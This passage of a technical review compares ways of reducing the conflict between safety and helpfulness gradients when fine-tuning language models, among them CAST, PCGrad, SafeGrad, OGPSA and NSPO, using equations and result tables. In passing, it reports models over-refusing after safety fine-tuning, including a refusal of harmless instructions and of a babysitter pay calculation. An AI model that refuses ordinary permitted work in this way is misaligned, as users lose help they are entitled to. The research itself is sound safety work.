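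Small batches also hide conflict. Suppose that each measured gradient is the true average gradient $\mu$ plus independent noise, whose expected squared length is $\sigma^2/B$ for a batch of $B$ examples. The noise leaves the expected dot product unchanged but makes both gradients longer, so the measured cosine is roughly

$$\frac{\mu_s \cdot \mu_h}{\sqrt{\left(\lVert \mu_s \rVert^2 + \sigma_s^2/B\right)\left(\lVert \mu_h \rVert^2 + \sigma_h^2/B\right)}}$$

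where $s$ stands for safety and $h$ for helpfulness. If the noise term is nine times the squared length of the true gradient in both cases, a true cosine of −0.3 shows up as about −0.03.

The more parameters a model has, the closer to zero the cosine between unrelated gradients tends to be. The squared cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$, a result that *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) uses to model unrelated features. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and about 0.00001 in 7 billion. The cosine is negative half the time, so two unrelated gradients would conflict in about half of all training steps.

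The share of steps with a negative dot product therefore means little without the size of the cosine. By the first-order rule, a small step on helpfulness raises the safety loss by this fraction of the amount by which it lowers the helpfulness loss:

$$-\cos(g_h, g_s)\,\frac{\lVert g_s \rVert}{\lVert g_h \rVert}$$

Cosines of −0.3 and −0.001 both count as gradient conflict, but if the gradients are equally long, the safety loss rises by 30% of the helpfulness gain in the first case and by 0.1% in the second.

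*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) compares safety and helpfulness gradients during fine-tuning of a Llama model on SST2, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment. Their dot product was negative in "a large fraction" of the steps, but unrelated gradients would produce that too. Besides ordinary refusals, the paper's safety loss trains the model to refuse while its most important safety neurons are switched off, and some of the conflict may come from this unusual addition.

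### Conflict in individual attention heads

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, measured conflict separately for every head in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which have roughly 800 to 1,000 heads each. Their method, CAST, uses 500 MMLU questions for helpfulness and 500 plain harmful prompts from WildJailbreak for safety. It takes the gradients before safety training starts, and only for the query weights, one of several sets of weights in each head. The conflict score for head $h$ is

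$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\bigl(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\bigr)}{2}$$

which is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite.

A head with strong conflict may still be unimportant. To check this, Cai and colleagues switched off one head at a time and recorded how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate changed. They converted each change into a percentile rank between 0 and 1, written $\tilde{H}_{\text{gen}}$ for accuracy and $\tilde{H}_{\text{safe}}$ for refusal, and combined everything into one score:

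$$C(h) = O(h)\, \exp\bigl(\tilde{H}_{\text{gen}}(h) - \tilde{H}_{\text{safe}}(h)\bigr)$$

For example, a head with a cosine of −0.2 has $O = 0.6$. If it ranks at 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for refusal, the second factor is $e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$, and the score is about 1.09.

The published numbers do not quite fit this formula. The second factor alone, averaged within each of four equal groups of heads, ranges from about 1.1 to 2.4 in every model. Those are the values $\exp(\tilde{H}_{\text{gen}})$ would give without the refusal term, so the scores may not reflect how much a head matters for refusal.

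Conflict varies widely between heads. Converting the published averages of $O$ back into cosines gives these results, with the heads in each model sorted by gradient conflict alone:

| Quarter of heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most conflict | −0.26 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Second | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Least conflict | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

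In each model, about a quarter of the heads show clear conflict and another quarter show clear agreement. The average cosine over all heads is slightly positive, between about 0.01 and 0.05. This average weights every head equally, regardless of the size of its gradient, so it is not the cosine for the whole model.

Chance is unlikely to explain the extremes. One head in Llama-3.1-8B has about 524,000 query weights, so random gradients would typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in magnitude. Real gradients vary in fewer directions, which would make chance cosines larger, but −0.26 is more than a hundred times that magnitude. The heads with the highest combined scores lie mostly in the middle and later layers, though their exact positions differ between models.

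### What happens when training skips the high-conflict heads?

Cai and colleagues then trained each model on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half harmful and half harmless. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Some runs trained all the heads and others only a quarter. In this table, ability is average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the ASR is an average over three sets of harmful prompts. All figures are percentages, and those for the trained models are averages over three runs.

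| Heads trained | Llama ability | Llama ASR | Qwen ability | Qwen ASR | Mistral ability | Mistral ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 32.8 | 76.9 | 42.7 | 35.5 | 49.9 |
| All | 36.8 | 9.4 | 49.9 | 11.3 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 5.6 | 70.5 | 21.4 | 30.9 | 33.9 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 | 8.2 | 54.8 | 22.7 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 | 7.4 | 73.3 | 18.5 | 32.5 | 34.9 |

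Training only the quarter of heads with the lowest conflict scores preserved more ability than training the quarter with the highest scores in all three models. Cai and colleagues conclude that skipping high-conflict heads protects ability without compromising safety, but this holds only for Llama. In Qwen and Mistral, training the lowest-scoring quarter left the attack success rate 7 to 8 points higher than training all the heads. Training a random quarter also preserved most of the ability, so much of the benefit comes from training fewer heads, whichever ones they are.

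Another Llama result tests this conclusion more directly. When Cai and colleagues skipped only the highest-scoring quarter of heads and trained the rest, ability was 56.0% and the ASR was 4.9%, compared with 57.8% and 5.3% when they skipped only the lowest-scoring quarter. In both cases, ability was about 20 points higher than when they trained every head. If the high-conflict heads caused most of the damage, skipping them should have helped much more than skipping the lowest-scoring ones.

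Training all the heads hurt mathematics most. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.0% to 24.2%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.6% to 67.8%. Models trained this way often gave a final answer without working through the problem, and one refused to calculate a babysitter's pay. The training data contained no general mathematics examples, which may have made the models less likely to write out their reasoning without reducing their knowledge of arithmetic.

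Gradient conflict alone did not reliably predict these losses. For each quarter, Cai and colleagues divided the loss in ability by the gain in safety, then correlated this ratio with the quarter's average score. For MMLU, the combined score gave correlations of 0.94 to 1.00, while gradient conflict alone gave −0.13 for Llama, 0.52 for Qwen and 0.67 for Mistral. Each correlation uses only four points, so even the high ones are weak evidence.

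The scores also depended on the helpfulness data. When the researchers used 100 GSM8K problems instead of MMLU questions, training the lowest-scoring quarter of Llama's heads gave an average ability of 54.7%, compared with 62.1% for the next quarter up. They suggest that switching off a single head understates its importance for reasoning, because other heads can compensate. Conflict scores from one test may therefore be a poor guide to conflicts with another ability.

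### Does safety occupy only a few directions?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that safety gradients in aligned models lie in a low-rank subspace, where a few directions account for most of the gradient. Helpfulness gradients spread over many more directions. The two sets of directions were often negatively correlated, and a single example was enough to estimate the main safety direction.

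In *Safety at One Shot*, a companion paper by some of the same researchers, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3 8B on GSM8K, which raised its ASR from 1.5% to 7.6%. They then trained it for ten passes on a single refusal, which lowered the ASR to 0% and left its mathematics accuracy at 84.9%. One refusal also cut the ASR from 93.6% to 0% in a version whose fine-tuning data included 100 harmful examples. Such a quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed refusal without destroying it.

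The wording of refusals may explain part of the low rank. Many refusals begin with nearly the same apology, so their gradients would resemble each other even if the model recognised many kinds of harm in different ways. Kim and Kim's training examples give only a reason for refusing, so their gradients might spread over more directions.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They first fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on safety data mixed with one of three general datasets (OpenOrca, LIMA or UltraChat). The LIMA mixture gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss of general ability, while the OpenOrca mixture gave the smallest loss and a smaller safety gain. LIMA contains about 1,000 examples, so safety data may have made up a larger share of its mixture. Increasing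 the OpenOrca data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples while keeping 4,000 safety examples produced the same trade-off.

They then trained with LoRA on the 4,000 safety examples alone. The next table compares this with full fine-tuning, both on the safety data alone and with 12,000 OpenOrca examples added. All figures are percentages, and the ASR comes from WildJailbreak.

| Training | Qwen ASR | Qwen MMLU | Qwen maths | Llama ASR | Llama MMLU | Llama maths |
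|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full, with general data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

LoRA made both models much safer with little loss of ability. After full fine-tuning on safety data alone, Llama scored 9.34% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Mou and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless instructions, so the low score probably reflects over-refusal more than lost knowledge.

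To explain the difference, they compared each weight update, $\Delta W$, with the original weights, $W_0$. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts on them. Taking the top eight input directions of the update, $V_\Delta$, and of the original weights, $V_0$, they measured similarity as the largest entry in

$$V_\Delta^{\top} V_0$$

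The cosine similarity between a direction from the update and one from the original weights was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA puts safety in a separate subspace, where it doesn't disturb the model's other abilities.

LoRA itself could produce much of this separation. It normally starts from random input directions, and in 4,096 dimensions the largest of the thousands of cosines in this comparison would be about 0.06 by chance. A rank-eight LoRA update also cannot use more than eight directions, whatever data it is trained on. Updates trained on code or finance are a useful comparison because they also used LoRA but overlapped more with the original weights and reduced general ability more.

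But LoRA does not guarantee this result. Cai and colleagues also applied it to all the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and average ability fell from 66.1% to 36.8%. The two experiments used different safety data and trained different sets of weights, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no separate safety subspace. The researchers took the main directions of the weight changes made by alignment or safety training, then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics data or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of each new update that lay in those directions led to higher mathematics accuracy or greater harmfulness, depending on the data, than keeping the part that lay in random directions.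 When the update came from training on a mixture of both datasets, removing the part in the main directions reduced both accuracy and harmfulness.

They also measured the overlap between updates. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions of two updates, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. For random subspaces in $d$ dimensions, it averages $\max(k_1, k_2)/d$. All the updates overlapped more than chance, and safety updates overlapped more with useful updates than with harmful ones.

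This is strong evidence that the main directions of alignment training are not specific to safety, but it does not rule out a smaller set of safety-specific directions. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow ordinary instructions, so the main directions should matter for mathematics. The dedicated safety training used BeaverTails responses labelled safe, many of which may be ordinary helpful answers rather than refusals.

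Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations for harmful and useful prompts also overlap. This is compatible with the separate harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found, because two groups of activations can vary along the same directions while their averages differ along one of them. A measure of subspace overlap can miss that difference.

The disagreement matters for gradient surgery. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the part of each safety gradient that lies in a capability subspace. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* uses a similar projection in reinforcement learning. If safety and capability learning share their most effective directions, these projections could remove useful safety training along with the conflict.

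### The alignment tax as an angle

Young gives the alignment tax a geometric definition, which helps to show what partial overlap would cost. The theory describes activations at one layer, where a unit vector $v$ marks the direction of greater safety and each general ability has a direction of its own. Together, the ability directions span a capability subspace. If $P_C v$ is the part of $v$ that lies in this subspace, the tax rate is

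$$\tau = \lVert P_C v \rVert^2$$

The rate is 0 if safety is perpendicular to every ability and 1 if its direction lies entirely in the capability subspace.

Suppose there is only one ability, and its direction makes an angle of 60° with the safety direction. The tax rate is $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$. If training can move the activations by at most a distance $B$ and must leave the ability unchanged, the largest possible safety gain is

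$$B\sqrt{1 - \tau} = B\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87B$$

A model could therefore get 87% of the maximum safety gain at no cost to the ability.

Because the tax rate squares the cosine of the angle, it cannot show on its own whether the two directions agree or conflict. The rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, but moving the full distance $B$ in the safety direction raises the ability by $0.5B$ at 60° and lowers it by $0.5B$ at 120°. Young's equations allow for the increase, which the paper calls a negative tax.

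Small overlaps with many abilities can add up. If $m$ abilities have random directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected tax rate is $m/d$. With 4,096 dimensions, 100 abilities give a rate of about 0.02, and 99% of the safety gain is achievable without harming them. With 2,048 abilities, the rate is 0.5 and that share falls to 71%, although the cosine between the safety direction and each ability's direction is typically about 0.016.

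Young predicts that larger models can reduce this accidental overlap because they have more dimensions to separate features. Other overlap may come from the tasks themselves and persist at any model size. For example, persuading people and manipulating them both require inferring what they believe.

The theory assumes that safety and each ability correspond to straight directions in activation space, and that training makes only small changes. It also averages over prompts, although the same weight update changes each prompt's activations differently. Young derives the results mathematically and does not test them on a model, so the 60° angle is only an illustration. Cosines between parameter gradients, such as those from CAST, cannot directly replace it because they measure angles in parameter space rather than activation space.

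### Can both findings be true?

Conflict can be common even if the safety and helpfulness gradients are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a helpfulness gradient has length 10 and a component of −0.1 along the safety gradient. The cosine is only −0.01, but a step moves the parameters by $0.1\eta$ in the direction that raises the safety loss, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the component stays the same for 1,000 steps, the movement totals $100\eta$. If its sign is random from step to step, most of the movement cancels and the total is typically about $3\eta$.

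Whether the conflict persists across steps therefore matters as much as its size in a single step. Persistent conflict would also fit the finding by Zhang, Hu and colleagues that safety gradients occupy few directions and that helpfulness gradients often oppose them. Most of a helpfulness gradient could have no effect on safety while a small part consistently weakens refusal.

An average cosine near zero can also hide strong conflict in some parts of the model. In CAST's measurements, heads with negative cosines nearly balanced those with positive ones, but their effects on behaviour may not cancel because some heads matter more than others.

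The geometry can also change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that curvature in the loss can turn fine-tuning updates towards directions that affect safety, even if the first updates avoid them. A simple calculation shows how quickly the damage could grow. If the path bends steadily, the distance moved in a sensitive direction after time $t$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, where $a$ measures how sharply it bends. If the safety loss starts at a minimum and has curvature $\kappa$ in that direction, it rises by

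$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\left(\frac{a t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\kappa a^2 t^4}{8}$$

The paper derives a law in which damage grows with the fourth power of training time, and uses it to explain why safety can fail suddenly during fine-tuning. Under this law, doubling the training time would increase the damage sixteenfold. CAST maps conflict only once, before safety training, so it would miss any conflict that develops later.

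## What does gradient surgery do to the conflict?

If a small part of each helpfulness gradient weakens refusal, gradient surgery can remove that part before the update, usually by projection, and keep the rest. Published methods differ mainly in which gradient they change, and therefore in which objective they protect.

### Removing the part that conflicts

The best-known method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, developed it for image recognition and robot control. Each training step works as follows:

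1. Compute a separate gradient for every task.
2. Take one task's gradient, $g_i$, and compare it with the gradients of the other tasks in random order.
3. Whenever the dot product with another task's gradient $g_j$ is negative, subtract the part of $g_i$ that lies along $g_j$:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$$

4. Repeat this for every task, add up the results and pass the total to the optimiser.

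After the subtraction, $g_i$ is perpendicular to $g_j$ and no longer conflicts with it. PCGrad does not alter gradients that agree, so training on one task can still improve another.

Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble when one is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. The longer gradient then dominates the update, and because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and harms the other task more than the gradients predict. They do not think conflict is harmful on its own, because the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss.

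For two tasks, they prove that one PCGrad step gives a total loss at least as low as an ordinary step if the curvature is high enough, the step is large enough, and

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) \le -\frac{2\,\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + \lVert g_2\rVert^2}$$

If the gradients are equally long, the right-hand side is −1, so they must point in exactly opposite directions. At a cosine of −0.05, one gradient must be about 40 times as long as the other. These conditions guarantee an improvement, but PCGrad may also help when they do not hold.

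This result requires a step size of at least $2/L$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the total loss can change. The proof that PCGrad converges covers only steps of up to $1/L$. The proven advantage therefore applies to large steps, where ordinary gradient descent can overshoot, as it did with the loss $\theta^2$ at a learning rate of 1.5.

With three or more tasks, a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed, so the result depends on the order of the projections. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the random order matters in practice, and suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may therefore not always be right. It also points out that PCGrad's steps do not optimise a clear objective.

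### Three updates from the same two gradients

Suppose the helpfulness gradient is $g_h = (3, 1)$ and the safety gradient is $g_s = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. The two projections are

$$g_h' = (3,1) - \frac{-2}{2}(-1,1) = (2,2)$$

$$g_s' = (-1,1) - \frac{-2}{10}(3,1) = (-0.4,\,1.2)$$

The last two columns give the dot product of each update with each original gradient, which measures progress by the first-order rule.

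| Update | Direction | Progress on helpfulness | Progress on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, $g_h + g_s$ | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| Project helpfulness only, $g_h' + g_s$ | (1, 3) | 6 | 2 |
| Project both, $g_h' + g_s'$ | (1.6, 3.2) | 8 | 1.6 |

As with the coding and safety gradients earlier, the plain sum makes no progress on safety. Projecting the helpfulness gradient restores the full progress that the safety gradient would make alone, but reduces progress on helpfulness by a quarter.

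For steps of equal length, projecting both gradients, as PCGrad does, raises progress on safety from 0 to 0.45 but lowers progress on helpfulness from 2.83 to 2.24. This tradeoff is easy to miss when step lengths aren't matched, because the PCGrad update is longer, at 3.58 compared with 2.83 for the plain sum. The plain sum always gives the fastest first-order fall in total loss for a given step length, so surgery makes less total progress but divides it more evenly.

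The update (1, 3) also equals $g_h + 2g_s$, so doubling the weight on safety would have produced the same step.

### Protecting refusal from a customer's data

SafeGrad projects only the helpfulness gradient. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, some of which may pair harmful prompts with harmful answers. The company holds a small set of safety examples and computes two gradients at every step, $g_{\text{user}}$ from the customer's data and $g_{\text{safe}}$ from its own. If they conflict, SafeGrad projects the customer's gradient and then combines the two:

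$$g = g_{\text{user}}' + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\rho$ was 1 in most experiments. The safety gradient stays whole, so a small enough step always lowers the safety loss.

SafeGrad also uses an unusual safety loss. It penalises the difference between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the model in training, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, instead of training on written refusals. This provides a target for every possible next token, whereas a written refusal provides only one.

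Yi and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews from SST2, with 100 safety examples available. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The first two columns give Gemma-3-4B's ASR when 5% and 25% of the customer's examples were harmful. The other columns give averages over five harmful shares between 5% and 25%. All figures are percentages.

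| Training | Gemma-3-4B, 5% harmful | Gemma-3-4B, 25% harmful | Gemma-3-4B, average | Llama-3-8B, average | Qwen2.5-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's data only | 34.9 | 53.8 | 49.4 | 53.1 | 45.5 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 37.5 | 22.8 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

Mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad when harmful data was rare, but SafeGrad worked much better as harmful data became common. SafeGrad reduced accuracy on the customer's task only slightly. With SafeGrad, Gemma classified 93.7% of reviews correctly on average, compared with 94.3% after fine-tuning on the customer's data alone.

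These methods differ in their safety loss as well as in projection. With 20% harmful data, Gemma's ASR was 32.7% after mixing, 11.7% with SafeGrad and an ordinary refusal loss, and 4.4% with SafeGrad and the KL loss. The choice of loss mattered even more with only ten safety examples, where ASR was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the ordinary loss.

SafeGrad also gives safety more weight than data mixing does. Mixing 100 safety examples with 1,000 others makes safety about 9% of the data, while SafeGrad weights the safety and customer gradients equally in every step. A run that added the two gradients without projection would isolate the effect of projection, but Yi and colleagues did not report one.

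The SafeGrad paper measured how the conflict grows with the share of harmful examples in the customer's data. The cosine similarity between the safety gradient and the gradient from the customer's data was 0.02 when that data was clean, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. SafeGrad therefore mainly removes the effect of examples that teach the model to answer harmful prompts. On average, it would have had little to remove from film reviews, so these results provide little evidence about whether surgery helps when the other data is ordinary helpfulness data.

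### Protecting general ability from safety training

The opposite approach changes the safety gradient. Sun and colleagues call their method orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). It computes a gradient on each of several small sets of general data and finds perpendicular unit vectors that span them. With these vectors as the columns of $U$, the safety update becomes

$$g_s' = g_s - U\,U^{\top} g_s$$

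This direction lowers the safety loss faster than any other that leaves the general losses unchanged to first order. In the earlier example, with helpfulness as the only general loss, the safety step changes from (−1, 1) to (−0.4, 1.2). Its effect on helpfulness goes from −2 to 0, and its progress on safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

OGPSA doesn't check for conflict first, so it blocks positive transfer along with interference. If part of a safety gradient would have improved general ability, OGPSA removes that part, whereas PCGrad would keep it.

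Sun and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 safety examples from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 200 general examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chat responses, and 200 from HaluEval, which tests for false statements. For comparison, they also trained on the safety data mixed with 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, without projection.

The next table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions. Higher scores are better on every test.

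| Model | Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None added | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama | Safety only | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama | With general data | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 4.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama | OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen | None added | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen | Safety only | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
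| Qwen | With general data | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen | OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

OGPSA recovered nearly all of Qwen's loss on IFEval and about 60% of Llama's. Qwen stayed about as safe as after safety training alone, but Llama's WildChat score fell from 59.4 to 45.8. Qwen's MMLU score was also slightly lower than after safety training alone.

Adding general data preserved Llama's IFEval score slightly better than OGPSA did, but most of the safety gain disappeared. The mixture had equal numbers of safety and general examples, but the general examples were much longer. In supervised fine-tuning, they raised the total from 4.0 million to 25.2 million tokens, so only about 16% of the tokens were safety data. A smaller amount of general data might have given a better balance.

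Sun and colleagues summarise these results with an average gain, which OGPSA raised from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama and from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen. These figures match the average percentage change from the original model over ten tests, so a small change from a low starting score can raise the average a lot. Llama's SimpleQA score was 3 percentage points higher with OGPSA, which is 158% of its original score of 1.9. SimpleQA alone adds 15.8 points to Llama's average, more than the whole improvement, and accounts for 7.5 of Qwen's 8.8 points, so the scores on individual tests are better evidence than the average.

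The projection protects only what its reference data covers. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO alone, its SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 1.57. Adding the projection with only UltraFeedback as reference data raised the score to 1.94, while using only HaluEval raised it to 3.17. Using both raised it to 3.35 and gave better results on instructions and helpfulness than HaluEval alone.

The reference gradients also go out of date as the parameters change. Recomputing them every five steps gave the SimpleQA score of 3.35, but computing them only once gave 1.50, no better than DPO without projection. Recomputing them every two steps instead of every five raised StrongReject from 72.6 to 80.6 but lowered IFEval from 63.4 to 59.9.

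Surgery also increased safety in some runs. Qwen scored 63.6 on StrongReject with DPO alone and 72.6 with OGPSA. The first-order argument does not predict this, because removing part of the safety gradient should slow progress on the safety loss. The loss and the test score may not move together, or the projection may steer training towards a different solution over many steps.

### Leaving general activations unchanged

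A projection can also protect the outputs of a layer instead of a loss. The method in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, called NSPO, starts by running general text through the model. For a weight matrix $W$, it collects the activations that enter the matrix and puts them in the columns of $K$, so the outputs are $WK$. Suppose safety training changes the weights by $\Delta$. If $\Delta K = 0$, then

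$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

and the outputs for this text stay exactly the same. The null space is the set of changes that satisfy this condition. If every change to the model satisfies it, the first layer passes on the same outputs, so the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on to the end. The condition holds for changes of any size, whereas the guarantee for OGPSA holds only for small steps.

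For example, suppose the sampled activations for general text all have the form $(x, 0)$. Safety training can then change any weight that acts on the second number. This changes the output for a harmful prompt with activation (1, 2) but not for a general prompt with activation (3, 0). But if a mathematics problem outside the sample has activation (3, 0.5), its output changes too. The guarantee covers only the sampled activations and others that use only the same directions.

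Even on the sample, the guarantee is approximate. The sample contains far more tokens than an activation has entries, so usually no direction is completely unused. NSPO therefore finds the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$, a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each one is the total squared size of the sampled activations along it. NSPO treats eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero and projects safety gradients onto the matching directions. The remaining error satisfies

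$$\lVert \Delta K \rVert_F \le \sqrt{0.0005}\;\lVert \Delta \rVert_F \approx 0.022\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_F$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ measures the overall size of a matrix. These errors are small at each layer but can build up across layers. An optimiser that rescales each entry of the projected gradient can also move the update out of the null space.

The experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, supplied the rewards. Training used about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the projection used 1,000 general examples covering everyday instructions, mathematics and code.

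The next table compares NSPO with DPO on three kinds of preference data. All figures are percentages. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, HarmBench ASR | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench ASR | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 7.50 | 75.44 | 13.83 | 81.65 |
| Helpfulness preferences only | 57.32 | 59.97 | 14.67 | 80.21 |
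| Safety preferences only | 5.67 | 62.55 | 18.33 | 80.67 |
| Half of each | 15.58 | 63.76 | 18.67 | 81.35 |
| NSPO | 0.18 | 76.42 | 0.50 | 81.96 |

Training Llama on safety preferences lowered its attack success rate by less than 2 points and its mathematics accuracy by almost 13. Mixing in helpfulness preferences recovered only about 1 point of accuracy and left the model less safe than before training. NSPO made the model much safer and kept its accuracy.

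On Llama, helpfulness preferences alone reduced accuracy even more than safety preferences did. The apparent large safety tax therefore seems to come more from this kind of preference training, or its settings, than from safety data in particular. On Qwen, none of the preference datasets changed accuracy by more than 1.5 points, and safety preferences raised the ASR instead of lowering it.

The helpfulness preferences also differ from ordinary helpfulness data because PKU-SafeRLHF ranks responses to prompts that are often harmful, so the more helpful response may be the one that complies. That would explain why these preferences raised Llama's ASR to 57.32%. They interfered directly with refusal in the mixture, so the result shows little about mixing safety data with mathematics or code.

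NSPO differs from DPO in its training algorithm as well as its projection, so comparing it with GRPO is a fairer test. GRPO without any constraint made the models safe but substantially reduced their general ability. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model protected ability but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability, which is the best evidence that the projection itself helped.

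GSM8K favours NSPO because the mathematics examples used to compute the projection come from the same dataset. Other tests in the paper suggest that the models kept most of their ability. Qwen's MMLU score was almost unchanged at 71.7%, but Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. The paper does not report an over-refusal rate, which matters because the reward covered only safety.

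BFPO, which combines safety and helpfulness labels in one loss, also preserved ability without projecting the gradient. It gave Llama an ASR of 4.16% and a GSM8K accuracy of 78.32%. NSPO was safer on this test, but BFPO kept slightly more mathematical ability.

Increasing the general sample from about 500 to 2,000 examples preserved more ability on average but made the models less safe. A larger sample uses more directions, which leaves a smaller null space for safety training. Lowering the eigenvalue cut-off has a similar effect. NSPO therefore shifts the trade-off between ability and safety but doesn't remove it. The differences were small and uneven on individual tests. With the largest sample, Qwen's ASR on ALERT, a set of harmful prompts, rose from 0.56% to 1.21%, while its ASR on AdvBench fell from 0.19% to zero.

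The same idea can protect refusal during later fine-tuning. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with a null-space method called GuardSpace. The resulting model had an average harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% for an earlier method, AsFT.

### When the preferences themselves conflict

When one response to a prompt is more helpful and the other is safer, a helpfulness objective and a safety objective rank the pair in opposite orders. At the start of DPO, their gradients for such a pair are exact opposites. If every pair conflicts like this, PCGrad reduces both gradients to zero and training stops, even if the developer wants to favour one objective.

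Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, let the developer set a weight $w_i$ for each objective. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$ and adds a correction. It adapts the method in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, which searches near the average gradient for the update that most helps the objective making the least progress. The search gives a correction weight $p_i$ to each objective, and RACO caps each one at the developer's own weight:

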